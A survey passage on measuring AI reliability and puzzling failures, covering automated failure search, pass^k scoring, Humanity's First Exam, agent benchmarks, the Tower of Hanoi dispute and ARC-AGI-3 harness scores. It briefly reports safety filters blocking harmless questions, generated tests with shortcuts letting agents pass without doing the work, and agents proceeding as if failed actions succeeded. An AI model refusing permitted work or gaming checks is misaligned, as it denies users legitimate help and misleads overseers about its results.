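Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, describe a search of this kind for questions with definite answers. It starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. At each step it either moves to a new topic or writes a close variant of an earlier question. To decide which earlier question to build on, it gives each one a score:

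failure rate + *β* √(log *N* ÷ *n*)

The first term favors questions whose variants have often caused failures. The second favors questions that the search has rarely tried, where *n* is the number of attempts from that question and *N* is the number from the question before it in the search. The constant *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The model that writes the questions can run code and search the web to check its reference answers, and each test costs less than ten cents.

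A search for failures can also improve with training. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask questions about images that another model would answer incorrectly. The trained model found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that none of the alternatives tested.

The main risk is that the search finds faulty questions rather than real failures by the model. Human raters judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct. In one set of runs, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions. If about 6% of those questions had wrong reference answers, and GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on all of them, roughly a fifth of its apparent failures would not be real. The problem grows as models improve, because real failures become rarer while the faulty questions remain.

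Several of the same researchers later searched for failures in agents, which is harder because each test needs a working environment as well as a question. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of model and harness. Starting from 14 existing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol built new ones, each with instructions, files, a program to check the result and a reference solution. The search produced 347 test environments and 1,244 failures. The system sorted the failures into 565 groups and wrote a distinguishing description for 536 of them. One describes agents that kept planning a necessary step but never took it before the run ended. However, 361 of the groups contained only one failure, so most groups are not yet evidence of a pattern.

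Of 1,451 attempts to build a test, the system rejected 987 (68%) as faulty. It rejected 349 because the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A second session of GPT-5.6 Sol read the remaining candidates and rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that would have let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

When the researchers checked 20 of the accepted environments by hand, six were faulty. One had a wrong expected answer and the other five had an unclear output format. With a sample this small, the true share of faulty environments could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. An unclear format does not always cause a failure, though. In a separate check of 940 failures, only 1.9% were attributed to formatting and 3.1% to the harness.

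The explanation for a real failure can be wrong, and even a plausible one is a poor guide to what an agent will do next. ProbeAgent tests an explanation by building new tasks that should trigger the same mistake. For example, if an agent analyzed a spreadsheet but never saved its report, the next task might be a database query that also ends with saving a file. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on 119 explanations, 94 of which had at least the required three new tasks. The mistake never recurred in 48 of those 94 cases, and it recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks in only 20 cases.

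These searches also look for any failure, whether or not people would find the task easy. The failure rate that ProbeLLM found in OpenAI's models fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the remaining errors shifted to specialist subjects. One group concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of how certain molecules absorb microwaves in a magnetic field. Few people could answer such questions, so these errors are not puzzling in the sense used here. To find puzzling failures, researchers would also have to try the questions on people, as Kelly and colleagues did.

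## How often do the best models get easy questions right every time?

Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how many easy questions a model answers correctly every time, even after small changes to the wording or the picture. The coffee mugs question comes from this benchmark. Repeating a question matters because a language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can get the same prompt right once and wrong the next time.

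### How the researchers chose the questions

The researchers started with posts on X and Reddit that showed elementary mistakes by new models, then added published lists of failures and school-level exam questions. They sorted the resulting 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills, such as reading text in an image or tracking an object through a series of moves.

They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted each seed four times, and at least one model had to fail. 321 seeds met these conditions.

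Next, they gave each seed a family of variants that test the same skill with the same logic. One seed shows a sentence in colored letters and asks for the color of the second letter of every word. Its variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Every variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time out of seven. Six seeds did not yield enough such variants, which left 315 families.

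Four people tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers kept the 251 families whose seeds at least three of the four had solved, then cut these to 136 after auditing them for faulty questions. They trimmed each family to one seed and three variants. The resulting 544 prompts cover 20 of the 23 skills, and 316 of the prompts include an image.

Google keeps 432 of the prompts private to limit contamination. It launched the benchmark on November 24, 2026 with a three-week contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

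### Measuring repeated success

Researchers who test code-writing models often use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This suits programming, where a developer can run every attempt and keep one that works. But a model that handles refund requests gets only one attempt with each customer, so in *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

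If a model gets *c* of *n* recorded attempts right, the estimates are:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*.

Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and set *k* to 4. Suppose a model gets five of the six right. Any four of its answers must include a right one, so pass@4 is 1. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. If the model gets three right, pass@4 is still 1, but pass^4 is zero.

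The main score in *Humanity's First Exam* estimates the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values. Each family has 24 recorded answers, and a single wrong one lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

Small error rates add up quickly under this rule. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time has about an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of getting all 16 answers right. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 44%.

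### What the 18 models scored

The researchers tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without tools. The table gives results for seven of them at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | Single answers (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | Whole family, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
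| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

With only 136 families, the family scores have wide margins of error, about 4 points either way for Astra and 7 for Claude Fable 5.2, so models in neighbouring rows may not really differ.

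Astra's family score was 92.4%. Its 97.8% accuracy would have given a score of about 70% if its errors had been independent, but most of its roughly 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts came from about 11 prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking again or taking the most common of several answers would not help with those prompts, though either would help more with a model that fails intermittently. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts a model always got wrong, and half from prompts it got wrong only sometimes.

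Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying capability. Their evidence is that the top 12 models got at least one answer right in 99.3% to 100% of families. This test is very easy to pass, since a model could get three of a family's four prompts wrong every time and still succeed. Astra's scores on individual prompts suggest the opposite. Its pass@4 is almost the same as its pass^4, so it could either answer a prompt reliably or hardly answer it at all.

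Some attempts failed because they produced no answer. Anthropic's safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Refusals, answers cut off by a length limit and software errors together lowered Claude Fable 5.2's score by about 3 points, so they explain little of the gap between it and Astra.

### Most of the errors are visual

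To find out what went wrong, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 classify one wrong answer from each of the 1,492 combinations of model and prompt that had produced any. It attributed 73% of these answers to errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so visual errors would be common even if models handled text and images equally well, but they would make up less than 73% of the total.

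In 40% of the failed combinations, the answer was off by one or had one wrong element. In 16%, the error involved something partly hidden, such as a key in a bunch of keys. Another 8% of wrong answers fitted a more familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, like the advice to walk to the car wash.

Extra reasoning helped much more with rules and symbols than with pictures. The next table gives each family's scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

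| Model | Mathematics and symbols, low | Mathematics and symbols, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |

Across all 18 models, higher reasoning effort raised family scores by an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict constraints, such as a required answer format, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in images. A model can check a sentence word by word as it writes, but writing more doesn't help it tell apart the keys in an image of a bunch of keys. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 little on ActiveVision, the harder visual test by Zhang and colleagues.

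The models often needed little reasoning. Astra averaged 14 tokens at low effort and 204 at the highest, and its overall family score rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. Gemini 4 Neon went from 787 tokens to 9,852 with no clear change in its score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is an exception to the general pattern, with a rise of almost 20 points in its vision score.

Smaller models also made a mistake that more reasoning might not prevent. In 132 failed combinations, the model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of these came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the response reached the correct result and then gave a different final answer.

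### Why one prompt in a family fails

Models rarely failed most of the prompts in a family, so most failures probably didn't come from lacking a whole skill, such as counting. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one prompt that the model ever got wrong. The model answered the other three correctly all six times.

A statistical check gave the same result. If failures on the four prompts had been unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score would have been 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual score was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. For the top 12 models, the correlation between failures within a family ranged from 0.09 to 0.20, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together.

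But different models tended to fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the wrong answers on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models got that prompt wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced 11 failures.

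So something about particular prompts must make them hard for models from competing companies. The models may share a weakness that shows up only with some pictures, such as difficulty with overlapping objects. The adversarial photographs of 2013 also fooled networks other than the ones they were made for.

Another possibility is that models have the skill only up to a limit. Suppose four pictures show 7, 8, 9 and 13 overlapping keys, and most models can count only up to about ten. Those models would fail the last picture and pass the others. Dai and Fan found limits of this kind when they had models count repeated symbols. If the same thing happens here, a model that fails only one prompt in a family may still lack a capability, in this case counting larger groups.

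Every model could also struggle with a prompt because it is unclear or its reference answer is wrong. The researchers checked the spatial family and found neither problem, and an audit by Claude Fable 5.2 flagged only 3% of all wrong answers as possibly correct. But their human testers tried only the seeds, so nobody knows how people would have done on the variant that 15 models failed. For each of the top 12 models, pass^4 scores on seeds and variants differed by at most 4.5 points, so variants in general were not much harder.

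### How do people compare?

On the 136 seeds in the final benchmark, individual people were right 90.8% of the time. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts at the full set of prompts, so the best model is probably more accurate than a typical person working without tools. The 90.8% also overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had removed every seed that fewer than three of four people solved. Before that, people scored 80.3%.

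The researchers attribute all 50 human errors on the final seeds to mistakes by the testers, not to unclear questions. People made similar mistakes on some of the seeds the researchers had removed. Three of four people added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, and three of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

Nobody asked the same people to answer each question several times or to try the variants. If a person had 90.8% accuracy and made independent errors, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, for the same reason that the independence calculation was too low for Astra. Without a measured figure for people, we can compare the models' family scores only with a perfect score, and we don't know whether people are more consistent.

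The failures are not limited to questions people find hard. When the researchers kept only the 86 families whose seeds all four people had solved, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time hardly changed. Of the 18 models, 13 had lower family scores on these families than on the other 50.

People and models also had different weaknesses. People scored 76% on the mathematical and symbolic seeds, compared with 98% for models, and 84% on the visual seeds, compared with 83% for models. Across 19 skills, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the skills that were easier for people tended to be harder for models.

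People tried all 315 seeds, but the models' scores cover only the 136 that survived. However, the five models that the researchers used to choose the seeds showed the same order on all 315. The method of choosing seeds may also have produced part of the negative correlation. A simple picture may be enough to make a model miscount, but a logic puzzle that a model gets wrong probably has to be longer or more awkward, which makes it harder for people too.

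As with SaliTrap, the researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. But 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the selection did not target those models directly.

### Agents that repeat a whole job

*Humanity's First Exam* uses single questions, but companies increasingly want agents to complete jobs with many steps. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues had agents serve customers of an imaginary shop and airline. Another language model played the customer, and a program checked whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the shop's tasks on single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%.

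If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, much as Astra's errors were concentrated on a few prompts.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times each on tasks from τ-bench and GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They measured the consistency of a model's results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

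Consistency was low for every model. An overall reliability score, which also covered robustness to changes and the accuracy of the models' confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Most models still did well when the researchers made tools return errors, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

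Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero where possible. Results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. However, their consistency measure gives a model full marks even for failing a task every time, and the score falls if the model improves to solving the task half the time. Models can therefore improve slowly on this measure while making real progress on pass^*k*.

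*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and runs each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open model, on 57.4%. When all 20 attempts had to succeed, the scores were 47.5% and 17.6%, so the gap grew from 9 points to 30. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

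Similar gaps appear in programming. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering tasks. The best system had a pass^3, the chance of solving a task in all of three attempts, of 78.8%.

Agent results are weaker evidence of puzzling failures than results on single questions. Many of the tasks are long, and the researchers did not report how consistently people would do them. Part of the variation comes from the simulated customers, who word their replies differently each time. Li and colleagues used two language models to check 19,390 of these replies. The models flagged about 6% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies.

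The failed runs contain some elementary mistakes. Li and colleagues classed an average of 80% of failures across 14 models as tool problems, in which an agent did not recover from an error message, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the failed action had worked.

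## Which reported failures survive fairer tests and newer models?

Critics of AI failure lists often object that the test is at fault. For example, some of the failed runs that Li and colleagues counted may have been caused by the simulated customers, a few of which contradicted themselves. Critics also object that the lists go out of date within months because new models pass the old questions. Each objection holds for some well-known cases but not others.

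### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage to do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to tests that compare people with machines. Either can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

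For example, an image classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. If a tiny change to a photograph fools the classifier but not a person, that may be partly because the person can't see the change. Firestone recommended putting similar limits on people and machines. He and Zhenglong Zhou had already tried this in 2019 by showing people images that had fooled classifiers and asking them to guess the machine's label from a list. People guessed correctly more often than chance.

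In 2022, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, found a clear case of people and language models being tested unequally. Earlier work had suggested that people were better than models at sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty". But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had, even with deeper nesting.

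This argument can be taken too far, because someone can always claim that a model has a skill it failed to show. The claim is testable only if its defender names a change that should bring out the skill without giving away any of the answer. If the model then succeeds, the claim has support. The general instruction to check feasibility, which helped two models on SaliTrap, meets this standard. Even then, learning that another prompt would have worked doesn't help a user who already got bad advice.

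### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers published what became the best-known argument of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a program could make larger step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
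- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium puzzles but not on the smallest, and beyond a certain size both scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less intermediate text, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

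Alex Lawsen replied to Shojaee and colleagues within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the test had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, but added that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

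Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. The limit was therefore too low for the largest puzzles, and the Apple team dropped everything above 12 disks. But accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks, which needs 255 moves and only about 2,600 tokens. The first wrong move typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun in which the models' answers were never cut off.

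Lawsen suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal fortieth move. In a few trials, Lawsen also asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that they had learned the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it is a different skill from carrying out hundreds of moves.

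Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The puzzle can be easier with more pairs if the boat is larger, because there are many more ways to cross. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a concern. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

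The River Crossing result was partly due to a fault in the test, while the Tower of Hanoi result held up for the models of 2025. The Tower of Hanoi result may not show a failure of reasoning, though, because a model that makes a wrong move about once in 40 will almost never complete the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle, however well it understands it. But that error rate would also make the model fail the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, so the error rate must rise with the size of the puzzle.

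Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. Each step of a repetitive task requires a model to attend to a few tokens and ignore many similar ones. They assume that it does this slightly inaccurately, that the inaccuracies add up over the length of the task, and that the model makes a mistake once the total crosses a threshold. If there are two main directions in which the model can go wrong, their formula simplifies to:

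accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (*r* × *c*²))

Here *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate that depends on the model and prompt. With an invented *r* of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. This looks like a collapse on a graph, even though the model uses the same method at every length. The general formula fitted most of the eight tasks they tried on three models, though it failed completely on one. The fit doesn't prove that their account of attention is right, but it shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar sharp drops on other puzzles and gives the same warning.

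Newer models still fail at very long calculations without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models each solved 3 of 100 circuit problems at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, one solved 1 of 100 and the other solved none. When the models could run code, they did far better at great depth, in one case solving 44 of 50 problems.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam meant to test understanding. That is a fair reason to leave tools out of a test of unaided reasoning. But they did not give the puzzles to people, who would normally have the disks in front of them and wouldn't need to remember their positions. Nobody can say whether this failure is puzzling until someone tests people who have to write out 255 moves from memory.

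### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

ARC-AGI-3 did test people, but a dispute about fairness still followed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the benchmark. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

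The score measures efficiency. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and a model needs *a*, the model scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more in the total. A total of 63% could mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or that it played some levels perfectly and never finished others.

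The human baseline is also higher than it sounds. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. For each level, *h* comes from a middling performer among those who completed it, which excludes people who gave up. People can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

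In the same post, OpenAI traced its low scores partly to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarize old text instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

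The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, so the original comparison was unfair by Firestone's and Lampinen's standards. But the foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. A harness designed by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but the same model and harness still scored 0.0% in another. Much of the skill in the first game evidently came from the people who built the harness.

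In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them and their cost. In September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, all on private games.

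| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped Astra a lot when it had to rebuild its understanding from notes, but hardly at all when it could keep its earlier thoughts. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off.

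That headline goes too far, because the model mattered too. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Within the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Constantin is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes a change of model with a change of harness.

The adapter score is better for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking. It is also closer to what customers get. The standard score more narrowly measures how well a model plays when it has to choose what to write down for later use. It is meant to put different companies' models on equal terms, but it may not have done so in July. OpenAI's supporters complained that the foundation had accessed Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had, and Chollet partly conceded the point.

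### Failures that newer models outgrew

The standard harness also makes it possible to follow the failure over time. The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| About the end of July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
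| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In March, AI could not learn an unfamiliar game, but about six months later it could. The foundation is already developing a successor, planned for early 2027.

SimpleBench has followed a similar course. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wordings, which its makers designed so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench site used to say that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its makers have now struck out the claim. It was weakly supported even before that, because a model's score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 points, larger than the 1.8-point gap, and nine people are too few to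 estimate the human average precisely.

Some older predictions of lasting failure also turned out to be wrong. In 2022 and 2023, the Inverse Scaling Prize collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one, called hindsight neglect, the model had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. The question gave the odds, but larger models more often based their answers on whether the person had won. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested a model trained with about five times as much computation. Performance still declined with size on only four of the 11 tasks, and on six it fell and then rose. GPT-4 later answered all the hindsight neglect questions correctly.

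Not every such trend reverses. In September 2024, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained models had become less reliable in two ways. They solved harder problems than their predecessors but still missed some easy ones, so no level of difficulty was free of errors. They also gave more wrong answers where earlier models would have avoided the question.

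The second trend has since reversed in at least some models, such as GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. The first has weakened, but even GPT-6.2 Astra still gets a few prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong nearly every time.

### Was the repair general?

A failure can disappear because models have gained the missing ability or because developers have trained them on the published examples. Models that passed the published versions of the strawberry question and the Alice problem still made mistakes on close variants, which is a sign of such training.

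In 2024, scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 5% for GPT-4o to 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training set. That set is meant for training, and the test items were different, but the comparison with GPT-4o may not be fair. Later, Gemini 3's reasoning used ARC's colors, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the prompt gave the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not say which color each number stood for. This suggests that Gemini 3 had also seen ARC data in training.

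The foundation took this as a strong sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It describes two kinds of overfitting. In the first, developers can prepare a system for particular games. To show how little scores on the public games mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In the second, developers can prepare a system for the whole type of game, for instance by training it on millions of generated lookalikes. Keeping the test private prevents only the first kind.

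Several kinds of evidence can help to tell a general repair from a targeted one:

- Unpublished variants written after a model's release. Success on these rules out memorised answers.
- Related tasks in a different format. A model that has really learned to explore unfamiliar games should also get better at, say, working out an undocumented piece of software.
- Timing. If a model finished training before a failure became public, its success can't come from training on the published examples.
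- Training experiments. Researchers can fine-tune an open model on the known examples and see how far the improvement spreads, as they did with the Alice problem.

The evidence for Astra is mixed. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, and ARC Prize observed that the model wrote its own shorthand for the rules of each game, which looks more like learning than recall. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it practised on similar games. Marcus expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, where no program can check the answer. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) covered both the model's 100% score and users' complaints about its mistakes, but such complaints follow every release and are weak evidence of whether this particular skill carries over.

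Entries to the foundation's public contest can't settle the question either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an open model and scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. It ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The system did not train on the test games, and it learned each one by testing guesses and saving the confirmed rules in files. However, its files and instructions were designed for games of this kind, and Chollet excludes that sort of preparation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Claude models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. Their 99% is even weaker evidence, because it comes from the public games, and they reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result.

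### Questions chosen because a model failed them

The way researchers collect failures can make newer models seem to have fixed them. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 easy questions wrong 10% of the time, at random. Someone asks each question once and publishes the 100 or so that the model missed. If the same model tries those 100 again, it will get about 90 right. A newer model that is no better will also get about 90 right, and its developers will seem to have fixed 90% of the known failures.

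The same selection makes the original model look worse compared with its successors. If a question is on the list because GPT-5.5 missed it, GPT-5.5 has a disadvantage that later models don't. Researchers can correct for this by running the original model several times on every question before publishing, or by discarding the answers used for selection and collecting new ones.

Choosing questions that people solved has the opposite effect and raises the human score, as it did in *Humanity's First Exam*. ARC-AGI-3 likewise keeps only games that some people finished. Both filters are sensible, because a model's failure on a question that nobody can answer isn't puzzling. But if a benchmark uses the same people's answers to select the questions and to calculate the human score, it will overstate the gap between people and models. Testing a second group of people on only the final questions would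 give a fairer score.

Selection matters less when different models repeatedly fail the same question, because chance can explain a single miss but not repeated failures across models. Most models repeatedly failed one spatial prompt in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Criteria for a robust failure

These disputes suggest what a report of a failure should establish before anyone relies on it:

1. The question has a defensible answer, and someone other than its author has checked that it can be solved.
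2. People who played no part in choosing the question do well on it, with the same instructions, practice, memory and tools as the model.
3. The model fails on most of several fresh attempts, and on new variants as well as on the original.
4. It still fails with enough room to answer, a harness that keeps its earlier reasoning, high reasoning effort, and a general instruction to check its work.
5. The report states whether the model could use tools, since a failure without them may not affect someone whose model can run code.
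6. A claim that the failure will last rests on results from several generations of models, including some that came out after the questions were written and could not have trained on them.

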